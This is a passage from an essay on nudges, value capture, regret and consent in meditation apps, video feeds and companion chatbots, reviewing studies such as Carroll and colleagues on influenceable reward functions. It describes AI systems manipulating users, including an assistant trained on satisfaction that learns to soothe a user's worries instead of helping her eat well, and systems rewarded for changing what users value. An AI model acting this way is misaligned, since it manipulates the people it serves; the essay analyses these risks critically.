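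Mary's case is harder. She is enrolled by default in a cheap, basic health plan, likes it and has no interest in switching. If the default had been an expensive, comprehensive plan, she would have liked that just as much. Sunstein accepts that the standard cannot settle which default is better, because Mary would approve of either, and that someone has to assess her welfare more directly. The standard still excludes any plan she would dislike. Sunstein admits some discomfort with nudges that create their own approval, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother. The meditation app's user may be in Mary's position, since very few people have a view about streaks before they start one.

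The economist Robert Sugden thinks this difficulty goes deeper. His reply to Sunstein, also titled *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), takes up Sunstein's example of Thomas, who is considering an operation. Thomas agrees to it if the doctor dwells on what he could lose by refusing, but refuses if the doctor dwells on what he could lose by having it. Sunstein says that Thomas will be happy either way. Sugden answers that Thomas's judgement depends on the context in which he makes it, so we cannot use it to decide which context to put him in. The judgement may not last either, since Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation.

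Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein need a *latent preference* to choose between Thomas's two judgements, meaning what Thomas would want in any context if he were fully informed and made no errors. This treats each person as a rational agent with settled wishes inside a psychological shell that makes mistakes. Sugden sees no psychological basis for believing that this inner agent exists. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, calls the critique powerful and looks for different foundations for measuring welfare without paternalism.

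The objection also applies to the late-night viewer. She made both her decision at half past ten and her choice at eleven in some context, yet we have been treating the first as her real judgement and the second as a lapse. Sugden accepts that the standard makes sense for someone who has a continuing preference to stop and feels unable to resist temptation, but he doubts that such people are common.

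Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, and 70% said they did. Sugden points out that the question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge, and that it covered any issue in any part of life. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is roughly one user in 900 each week, or one in 17 over a year if nobody pressed it twice. The figure probably understates the problem, since people who cannot resist gambling may also fail to press the button.

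Sugden judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever people turn out to prefer. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he responds to Christian Schubert's objection that this approach ignores people who want to develop by restricting their future options. He argues that it is compatible with self-development and that the wish to constrain oneself is less common than Schubert suggests. An endless feed would do rather well by Sugden's standard, because it offers a great deal and removes no options.

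His objection is strongest where people's judgements swing back and forth, as Thomas's do. But if the viewer says at breakfast, at lunch and at half past ten that she wants to be asleep by eleven, and changes her mind only while a clip is playing, we have fair evidence of what she wants without assuming that she has an inner rational agent. Researchers who measure regret about use also have to decide which of these moments to ask about.

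### Time to think and all the facts

Another way to choose between someone's judgements is to prefer those made with good information and without hurry. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, builds a test for AI-generated statements on this idea. A person is in *semi-ideal conditions* with respect to a choice if she

- has seen all the publicly available information that is relevant to it; and
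- has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

Tarsney's conditions do not assume that the person understands the information or reasons well. A statement is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse, under those conditions, as appropriate to her actual circumstances. It is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

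On this account, we can call a chatbot's remark manipulative without knowing what the chatbot intends. If the user would endorse going to bed, and the sad remark tends to keep him up, the remark is manipulative whether a writer composed it, the tuning favoured it or the model copied it from a novel. This holds even if he sees through it completely. The standard is deliberately subjective. Tarsney does not want AI systems to exaggerate the benefits of exercise for people's own good, because developers would be imposing their values on everyone else.

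Each definition covers cases that the other misses. The meditation app's false claim that most people who miss a day never come back may get a user to meditate, which she would endorse. The claim is then deceptive, but not manipulative with respect to that choice. Neither definition covers a guilt trip that contains no falsehood and pushes people towards something they would endorse. Janice's father, who made her feel too guilty to fly to New York, would not count as manipulative if she would have decided on reflection to stay at home. This gap results from Tarsney's decision to judge influence by its outcomes rather than its methods.

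Semi-ideal conditions are practical because researchers can roughly create them. They could record what people choose before and after talking to a chatbot, and what they endorse after examining the facts at length. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and suggests training other AI systems to do most of the checking. Sugden's objection would still partly apply, since the order in which people read the facts may affect what they endorse.

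More time and information also cannot correct for a change in a person's values. Someone who has used an app for two years will deliberate with the values she has now. The facts will help her pursue those values, but she won't learn from them whether the app should have changed her values.

### When the number becomes the goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a change of this kind in *Value Capture* (2024). A relative went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends would not go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that neither of them ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

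*Value capture* occurs when three conditions hold:

- a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming;
- their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one; and
- this version, without any adaptation, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

A person can use a number without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel better in her body can aim at a daily step count, ask herself after a few months whether she does feel better, and drop the target if she doesn't. A meditation app user can treat her streak the same way, occasionally checking whether she is any calmer.

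Nguyen thinks that value capture is often only partial. An academic may still say that he cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of his papers by its citation count. The meditation app's user might likewise say that she meditates to be calm, but check the counter to see whether she has had a good week. An endorsement test would miss this if it covered only her values in general. It would have to cover particular evenings, such as the one when she left a friend's party early to save her streak.

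It is hard to say what is wrong with value capture because people often agree to it. They buy a Fitbit because they expect the numbers to motivate them, and gamified apps, which award points and levels for progress, may help them overcome weakness of will. This looks like a gain in autonomy. Nguyen reports that an earlier version of the paper explained the harm as a violation of autonomy, but that the literature on relational autonomy undermined this argument. Everyone gets values from parents, friends and communities, so value capture cannot be wrong merely because the values come from outside.

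Nguyen's main argument is that people find out which values suit them by living with them for a while, noticing whether they are absorbed or bored, and adjusting. When he took up rock climbing, he at first tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, which made him miserable. He was happy once he began to look for elegant climbs and to do them as delicately as he could. People who adopt a ready-made measure and leave it unchanged miss this process. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, whom Nguyen cites, applicants to American law schools often asked themselves what they wanted from a legal education until a magazine began to rank the schools, after which most took it for granted that they should go to the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

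A streak is a crude measure because it gives the same credit for five distracted minutes as for an absorbing hour. Someone who gets most from two long sessions at the weekend will also lose it every Monday. But Nguyen presents value capture as a trade-off, and it is sometimes worth making. A beginner who would otherwise never practise may do better with a crude goal than with none.

### Two plans and two sets of values

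An invented example shows what value capture does to endorsement tests. Suppose a user of the meditation app values an hour of quiet practice at 5 and a streak day at 1. After some months with the app, she values them at 2 and 6. She could spend a week on either of two plans. Under plan A, she practises for three hours without opening the app, so she gets no streak days. Under plan B, she does a total of one hour in short sessions in the app and gets five streak days.

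| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| By her initial values | 3 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 15 | 1 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 10 |
| By her final values | 3 × 2 + 0 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 2 + 5 × 6 = 32 |

She would choose plan A under her initial values but plan B under her final ones. A much smaller change would have reversed her choice. If an hour is still worth 5, the plans tie at 15 each when a streak day is worth 2, and plan B scores higher when a streak day is worth more.

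Each row only ranks the plans for someone with those values, so we can't add up the columns or conclude that she has gained because 32 is more than 15. If we multiplied all her final values by ten, she would make the same choices, but the total for plan B would rise to 320.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. Standard methods train an AI system to maximise a total of rewards, with one fixed function scoring every step. Carroll and colleagues use a family of functions instead:

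total = Σ R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)

a<sub>t</sub> is what the system does at step t, s<sub>t</sub> and s<sub>t+1</sub> are the situations before and after that action, and θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so someone has to decide which θ to use for scoring. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no way for the system to behave is best according to every θ the person could come to have. The choice between the two plans is normatively ambiguous.

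Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing θ and found that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it often prevents the system from acting.

### Initial values, final values and values at the time

If we judge by the user's initial values, we choose plan A. That seems right for the meditation app, because making the user care about streaks then doesn't count in the provider's favour. But the same rule would keep people as they are. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial values would encourage those patterns, even if he was about to start questioning them himself.

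The rule of going by people's initial values can also push them into lives they hate. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that followed the rule would motivate him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

Judging by people's final values favours plan B, and would excuse almost any change that leaves people content. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. The assistant is trained to increase her later satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a reply after reading it, when any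 flattery has already affected them. The rule also forbids some things it should allow. Suppose the meditation app's user had asked on her first day for the streak to be removed if she ever became attached to it. A provider that agreed and kept its word would score badly by her final values, because by then she would want to keep the streak.

A compromise is to judge each week by the values she holds in that week. Suppose plan A leaves her values alone and one week of plan B changes them. Plan A scores 15 in both weeks. Plan B scores 10 in the first week and 32 in the second, so after two weeks it is ahead by 42 to 30. A system that maximised this total would give her a worse first week in order to change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues study cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the changed person could give higher average scores than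 the unchanged person ever would, this rule always rewards making the change over a long enough period. They also argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come close to following this rule.

Optimising only one step ahead does not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it increases engagement immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks but later erodes readers' trust in the platform, and YouTube explored optimising over longer horizons partly to avoid it.

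Three of the other rules are no better. The first uses the values people would have developed without the system, so a system following it would not try to help them develop further. The second forbids the system from changing how people's values develop at all, which would rule out most teaching. The third picks one set of values as correct, such as those people would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. This is close to a latent preference, and someone still has to decide what the correct values are.

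### Approval at every stage

Carroll and colleagues themselves propose that a system should act only in ways the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, in every state of mind they could reach. They call such behaviour *unambiguously desirable*. Among the behaviours that qualify, the system should choose one for which every alternative that is better by some of the person's values is worse by others.

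Suppose the user would practise for two and a half hours a week if she had never installed the app. That is worth 12.5 by her initial values and 5 by her final ones. Plan A scores higher on both, at 15 and 6, so it passes. Plan B scores far higher by her final values but only 10 by her initial ones, so it fails. If she would have practised for three and a half hours without the app, both plans fail and the provider should leave her alone. Both results seem sensible.

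The same numbers can describe a teenager learning the cello. At first he values an hour of television at 5 and an evening of cello practice at 1. After a year of lessons he values them at 2 and 6. Plan A is three hours of television and no cello, and plan B is one hour of television and five evenings of cello. If he would have watched two and a half hours of television without the lessons, the rule forbids plan B, as before. But few people would think a cello teacher had done anything wrong by changing him in this way, and many parents would pay for it.

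The rule is too strict because it lets the earlier self veto changes he cannot appreciate. It even gives a veto to people he will never become, since it counts every state of mind he could reach. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many situations doing nothing may be the only option that satisfies the rule. They also observe that changing the story while keeping the same mathematical structure can change whether we find an influence acceptable. The cello and the streak differ in how the change came about, and perhaps in how much each pursuit is worth, but the scores include neither difference.

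### Approval of the process

Nora Ammann argues that the way a value changes can make the change legitimate or illegitimate, whatever the new value is. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A system that strictly followed people's initial values would prevent legitimate changes.

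Ammann illustrates the distinction with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively to jazz for weeks until he begins to enjoy it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplies one video after another. Ammann suggests asking how far each person determined the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change is legitimate by this criterion, Elsa's is not, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

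This handles the cello case better than any rule about whose values count. If the teenager agreed to try lessons and could have given them up, the change was legitimate even though he would have opposed it beforehand. For the meditation app, it directs attention to details the provider controls, such as whether users can hide the counter and stop the reminders. In *Self++*, a proposal for combining AI with virtual and augmented reality, Piumsomboon (2026) similarly asks designers to preserve users' right to "endorse, contest, and override" what a system does, and to reduce support as users become more capable. A meditation app designed this way would send fewer reminders to someone who had formed the habit.

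But a test of process still permits too much. John and Shelley bought their Fitbits freely and could have taken them off at any time. Being able to stop is of little use to people who have been changed so that they no longer want to. If we ask them afterwards whether they approve of the process, they will answer with the values it gave them, so the original difficulty remains. Christman's conditions help a little, because they exclude approval that depends on self-deception, but a person can recognise without any self-deception that they have come to love a number.

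The test also rules out too much if we apply it strictly. Small children do not choose to learn to read, and they cannot stop the lessons. Someone with severe depression may be unable to direct a treatment that will change what he enjoys and cares about. We usually accept such influence because it benefits people, so the process cannot be all that matters.

It seems reasonable to ask that apps give adult users more than a way to opt out. Nguyen's distinction between using a number and being captured by it depends on whether people stop to compare the number with what they wanted. A provider could prompt that comparison by hiding the counter for a fortnight, showing users the reason they wrote down on their first day, and asking whether they want the counter back. A user who meditates as before and doesn't miss the counter has lost nothing. One who stops meditating and feels relieved has learned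 that she was meditating mostly to keep up the count. If she stops and regrets it, the counter was helping her do something she cares about, and she can turn it back on for that reason.

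## How much use people regret, and how it is measured

A provider can measure to the second how long people use its product, but it rarely learns whether they were later glad they spent the time. Economists often deal with this by assuming that choices reveal preferences. On this assumption, the late-night viewer who watched until half past twelve must have preferred watching to sleeping, because she could have put her phone down at any moment. A feed that keeps her watching longer would then be giving her more of what she wants, and engagement optimisation would serve her.

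### A user with two sides

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that inferring what users want from how much they use a product can mislead even a provider that wants only to make them happy. It compares the provider to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

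Their model gives each user an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered side, which cares about the session as a whole. A simplified version needs three quantities. After each item, the user goes on to another with probability q. Each item is worth v to the considered side, and the time it takes would have been worth c if spent on something else. On average,

number of items = 1/(1 − q)

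net benefit = (v − c)/(1 − q)

Here are two invented feeds:

| | v | c | q | Items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | +0.4 |
| Feed B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | −1.0 |

An item in feed A is worth slightly more than the alternative, and an item in feed B slightly less. But people are much more likely to continue with feed B, so it gets five times the use. A provider that compared the two on engagement would choose feed B, even though it leaves people worse off than if they had never opened it.

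The full model separates the two reasons for continuing. After each item, the considered side wants another with probability q, until at some point it has had enough. From then on it gains nothing more from the session, but the user leaves only when an item fails to catch the impulsive side. Each item catches the impulsive side with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. The averages become

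number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 3, c is 1 and q is 0.5, and that the provider can vary only the moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11 | −5 |

In every row the user gets the same two items that the considered side wanted. The rest is what it takes to get away.

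In the model, the considered side decides whether to visit at all and foresees how long the visit is likely to last, so users stop opening a feed that leaves them worse off. They would never open feed B, and would delete the app in the last row of the table, so the provider would see engagement rise steadily and then drop to nothing. That may be why some very heavy users suddenly quit. But foresight gives people only limited protection, because a provider that raised moreishness for as long as engagement kept rising would stop at 0.8, where sessions are three times their original length and the user gets no benefit from them.

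The objection also depends on people correctly estimating how much time a visit will take and thinking before they open the app. Someone may pick up a buzzing phone just to see who has written, then spend the evening on it without having decided to.

Engagement can still be a useful guide to what benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users almost as much benefit as they could get. They also show that engagement can mislead even when users are not impulsive, as when a provider offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed one short one. They treat the preferences of a person's considered side as the person's real ones. Sugden would not accept this, because he doubts that people have an inner rational agent. Experiments are needed to measure how far engagement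 and benefit diverge on real platforms.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whom they recruited through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. (The researchers call all of this social media, although it must include some ordinary reading and shopping.)

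The researchers gave a randomly chosen group the option of setting daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to choose it before the temptation arose. Using the limits was optional and unrewarded, but 89% of the group used them. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group, and the effect lasted for the full twelve weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. If people's use already shows what they want, it is hard to explain why they would pay to limit apps they could stop using for free.

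In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still spent 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group, which suggests that part of the original use was habit.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems, compounded by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed less than half of those 48 minutes, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. The estimated effect also varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%.

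The 89% who set limits are weaker evidence than they appear against Sugden's doubt that many people want to be protected from themselves, because the researchers had guided participants through setting limits that matched the amount of use they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues accept that merely offering the limits would have had less effect, and note that few people use the similar tools already on their phones. About 42% of participants had said at the start that they did not want to change how much they used their phones. The sample was also not representative of American adults, although the estimated effect of self-control problems rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the population.

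Participants also used these apps more than they had predicted. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original report of the experiment, concludes that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. This weakens the objection that people will avoid a feed that does them more harm than good, because they may not foresee the harm.

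People can use something too much and still gain from it overall. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of unwanted use at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that Americans get benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year from a single platform. Those estimates also have problems, because they depend on what people say they would need to be paid to stop.

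### The dispute over "addiction"

Economists call a product addictive if using it now leads people to use it more later and people who plan to cut down fail to. The experiment found both effects. Psychiatrists use a different standard, and their diagnostic manual, DSM-5, recognises gambling disorder, which involves persisting with a behaviour despite harmful consequences, but not social media addiction. Someone who regularly watches clips for fifteen minutes longer than planned could meet the economists' definition without being ill in any ordinary sense.

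Questionnaires can make the problem look larger than it is. In the same experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one of the signs that the researchers classed as moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one of the more severe signs. Over 70% reported the most common sign, checking the phone immediately on waking, which is difficult to avoid for anyone who uses their phone as an alarm clock.

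Docherty and Biega (2022) argue in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* that talk of addiction and of taking back control turns well-being into a matter of personal discipline, which suits companies because it leaves users responsible for the harm while profitable use continues. They want researchers to look at the conditions people live in as well as at their habits. For example, a man might talk to a companion chatbot all evening because he works nights and his friends have moved away. A time limit might cut his use by an hour without addressing the reason for it.

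A diagnostic label matters more for deciding whom to treat than for judging an influence. The late-night viewer has the same complaint about the feed whether or not a psychiatrist would diagnose her.

### Pauses, reminders and locks

Several apps try to reduce unwanted use by interrupting it. One of them, one sec, shows a short breathing exercise when users try to open an app they have selected, then asks whether they still want to open it. TIME reports a six-week study of 280 people in which the average user opened the selected apps 57% less, partly because users turned back at the pause in about 36% of attempts and partly because they tried to open the apps less often. A doctoral dissertation, *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, adds an online experiment with 500 people and reports that users became more satisfied with how they used their phones.

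Some of the sessions people abandoned probably were mindless, since a wish that disappears within a few seconds can't have been very strong. But people also give up things they mildly want when these become slower to get, as when they walk past a café with a queue, so a session abandoned during a pause wasn't necessarily unwanted. People who install one sec have also usually decided to cut down already, and some would have done so without it. Frederik Riedel, who makes the app, co-authored the longer-run study of 1,039 users by Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), so independent trials would be welcome.

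Randomised trials of similar tools have been small. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a three-week trial with 70 iPhone users of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder when a session passes the user's own time limit. People who had the app spent less time on the social media apps that troubled them most, but they gained no confidence in their ability to control their use, which may be because they relied on the app to stop them. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* reports a one-week trial of the iPhone's built-in limits, with only twelve people in one group and ten in the other.

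How hard a limit should be to override is still unclear. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let some participants override their limits at once, made others wait two, five or twenty minutes, and did not let others override them at all. If temptation passes quickly, even a two-minute wait might be enough, and someone with a good reason to use the app still could. Allcott and colleagues point out that users can usually dismiss the limits built into most phones immediately, when they are least likely to want a limit.

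### Giving up a platform

If people use social media much more than is good for them, they should feel better without it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this so far, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 American election. Independent academics ran the experiment with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off for only the first week.

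People who left Facebook for longer improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the others on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. This would move someone from the median to a little above the 52nd percentile. For Instagram the gain was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. By comparison, psychological interventions improve people's emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

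These effects are small, and sceptics are right that they cannot account for a collapse in anyone's mental health. But most of the time that people saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps on their phones, so the experiment did not compare using the platforms with being offline. It also left out the people who valued the platforms most, because everyone who took part had agreed to leave for $25 a week. The data come from 2020, before short video took over so much of social media.

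Newer studies have not settled the matter. In November 2025, researchers reported that young adults had significantly fewer mental health symptoms after cutting down on social media for a week, according to Michigan Public's *A short social media detox improves mental health, a study shows* (2025). However, The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) notes that this was not a randomised controlled trial and that participants spent slightly more time on their phones during the week than before, so less screen time can't explain any improvement. UBC Psychology's *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in* describes an experiment by Amori Mikami in which people who used social media more thoughtfully and people who gave it up both benefited.

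Researchers also disagree about what counts as a small effect. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes an argument that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would consider trivial, could add up to substantial harm across millions of young people. That is a good reason for a government to care, but an individual user can learn very little from an average of this size, because it could come from a slight change in everyone or a large change in a few.

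Measuring well-being is also different from measuring regret. In the experiment with time limits and payments, people who cut down reported fewer signs of compulsive use and better concentration, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. A person can reasonably regret spending an hour a day on clips instead of learning Italian, even if both would have left her in the same mood.

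### Staying because everyone else does

Some people wish they did not use a platform, even though they have no trouble controlling their use. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on going without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers could have real consequences, because the researchers might later offer a student a randomly chosen sum to deactivate an account. The table gives the average answers.

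| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while others are asked to as well | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone taking part on campus (including non-users' answers) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

A student who would need to be paid $55 to quit TikTok while other students stayed on it might still pay to have it removed from the whole campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. People who stay off a popular platform miss jokes, news and invitations, so they join, which makes staying off a little worse for everyone who hasn't joined. Among users who wanted a platform gone but stayed, fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The researchers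 found nothing similar for Maps, which only 5% of respondents wanted gone.

The shares depend on how researchers ask. Under the payment method, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The TikTok share may be lower on the direct question because many students would welcome four weeks without the platform but would not want to lose it permanently.

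Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, surveyed Americans and found that the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the platform but would demand $99 a month to give it up. Sunstein suggests that some people regard Facebook as a "wasting time good", which they choose to use but do not think worth paying for. He also thinks that many low answers are a protest against charging for something that has always been free. In an earlier experiment that he discusses, people were happier and less anxious after a month without Facebook, but the median participant still wanted $86 to stay off for another month. They may have cared about things other than their mood, such as keeping up with friends or politics. So neither what people would pay to use a platform nor what they would demand to leave it proves whether it is good for them.

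The focus app would do little for a student in a product market trap, because her use of Instagram already matches her judgement. She has correctly decided that she would lose more if she left by herself than if she stayed, but she would still prefer that nobody had it.

### Asking people what they want to see

Time limits and deactivation concern how much people use a platform, but a provider could also ask users about each item in their feed. In February 2023, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then said, for every post, whether they wanted to see others like it.

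Users liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the unranked ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18. The ranked posts also expressed considerably more anger. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking, so the company would have counted it as a success, including its choice of political posts. The ranking has changed since then, but the more recent study of 715 X users and their values found a similar conflict.

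Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by whether people said they wanted to see them. It contained less anger and was less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. The preference for fewer posts from the other side suggests that participants weren't answering to look broad-minded, although the wish to look good can bias stated preferences in general.

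In the newest experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants installed a browser extension that altered what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 American election. For example, some alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one added news from reliable sources.

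Taken together, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. A provider would have little reason to object to changes this small. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their well-being did not change. Less hostile content is evidently not always more enjoyable, and people on X spent slightly more time there with no sign that they were happier. The extension worked only on computers, so the experiment did not directly test feeds on phones, where people do much of their scrolling in bed.

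### From regret to manipulation

Regret is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. People regret staying up to finish a detective novel without blaming the novelist. In a survey described in the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would have preferred a world without any of those brands, even though a handbag does not adapt to its owner's behaviour or send notifications at bedtime. Conversely, someone whose app has changed what she values may be proud of her 200-day streak, and a user who never notices that a chatbot's sad remarks keep him talking has nothing specific to regret.

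Regret can also depend on luck. If the late-night viewer sleeps badly and does poorly in a meeting, she will blame the feed, but she might have forgotten it if the meeting had gone well. Limits set the day before are better evidence, because people choose them without knowing how things will turn out.

Under Noggle's Mistake Account, the feed manipulates the viewer if it leads her to act against her own judgement. The experiment with time limits makes it likely that many people do act against their judgement, but it does not show how much of this the provider caused. Researchers limited whole apps in that experiment and removed them in the deactivation experiments, so neither method can separate the effect of autoplay or ranking from the ordinary temptation of having something amusing within reach. Some of the 48 minutes a day might remain even if the feed were a plain list of friends' posts.

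A provider is well placed to test whether autoplay helps cause use that people had decided against. It could offer time limits prominently to a random sample of users, then switch autoplay off for half of those who set one. If the people with autoplay overrode their limits much more often, autoplay would be contributing to that use. The provider could run the same check on every new version of its ranking by counting broken limits as well as minutes watched. If it has seen such results and keeps choosing whichever version people watch longest, it can no longer say that it took their viewing as a sign of what they wanted.

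## Consent, self-binding and design that obstructs choice

A person who sets a time limit on an app is asking for their behaviour to be influenced. A person who taps "I agree" when they first open a video app is also asking for this, but in a much weaker sense. The student with the focus app and the viewer who meant to be asleep by eleven both installed their apps freely, and a provider may point this out in response to any complaint. Whether that is a good response depends on what makes consent valid.

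### Five conditions of valid consent

Accounts of consent in medicine and law differ in detail, but most include these conditions:

- *Information*: the person knows the facts that matter to the decision.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody forces or manipulates them into agreeing.
- *Competence*: they can understand those facts and weigh them up.
- *Defined scope*: they agree to particular things, as a patient who agrees to lose an appendix does not agree to lose a kidney.
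- *Power to withdraw*: they can end the arrangement later without paying heavily for it.

Jacobs divides consent to a persuasive product into four parts: the intended change in behaviour, the techniques, the messages or signals the user will receive, and the use of personal data. In her sketch of an app for people who want to drink less, the user answers "yes", "no" or "more info" to a separate question about each part, such as whether they accept up to five text messages a day. Jacobs adapts this approach from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that people need a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw their consent.

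Most products have no such questions. This table applies the five conditions to an adult who installs each running example in the usual way.

| | Focus app | Meditation app | Short-video feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | Mostly | Little about the ranking | Little about the tuning |
| Voluntariness | Yes | Yes | Usually, though friends' use adds pressure | Doubtful for someone with nobody else to talk to |
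| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, but doubtful in a crisis |
| Defined scope | Yes: chosen sites and hours | Partly: the provider can change the reminders | No: whatever raises watch time | No: whatever earns ratings and return visits |
| Power to withdraw | Not until noon | Yes, at the cost of the streak | Easy on paper | Easy on paper |

The products differ most on the condition of defined scope. The student can agree to a nine o'clock lock because tomorrow's lock will be the same as today's. The feed's provider changes the feed whenever a test shows that a new version increases viewing time, so a viewer's agreement in January would have to cover techniques that nobody has thought of yet. Agreeing to any technique that increases viewing time would set a scope of sorts, but few people would agree if the terms were put that way.

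Most users scroll past the terms and tap "OK". The legal scholar Paul Bernal, cited by Jacobs, calls this "click-wrap consent" and considers it close to meaningless. Asking for consent in separate questions might help, though people could learn to tap through those too.

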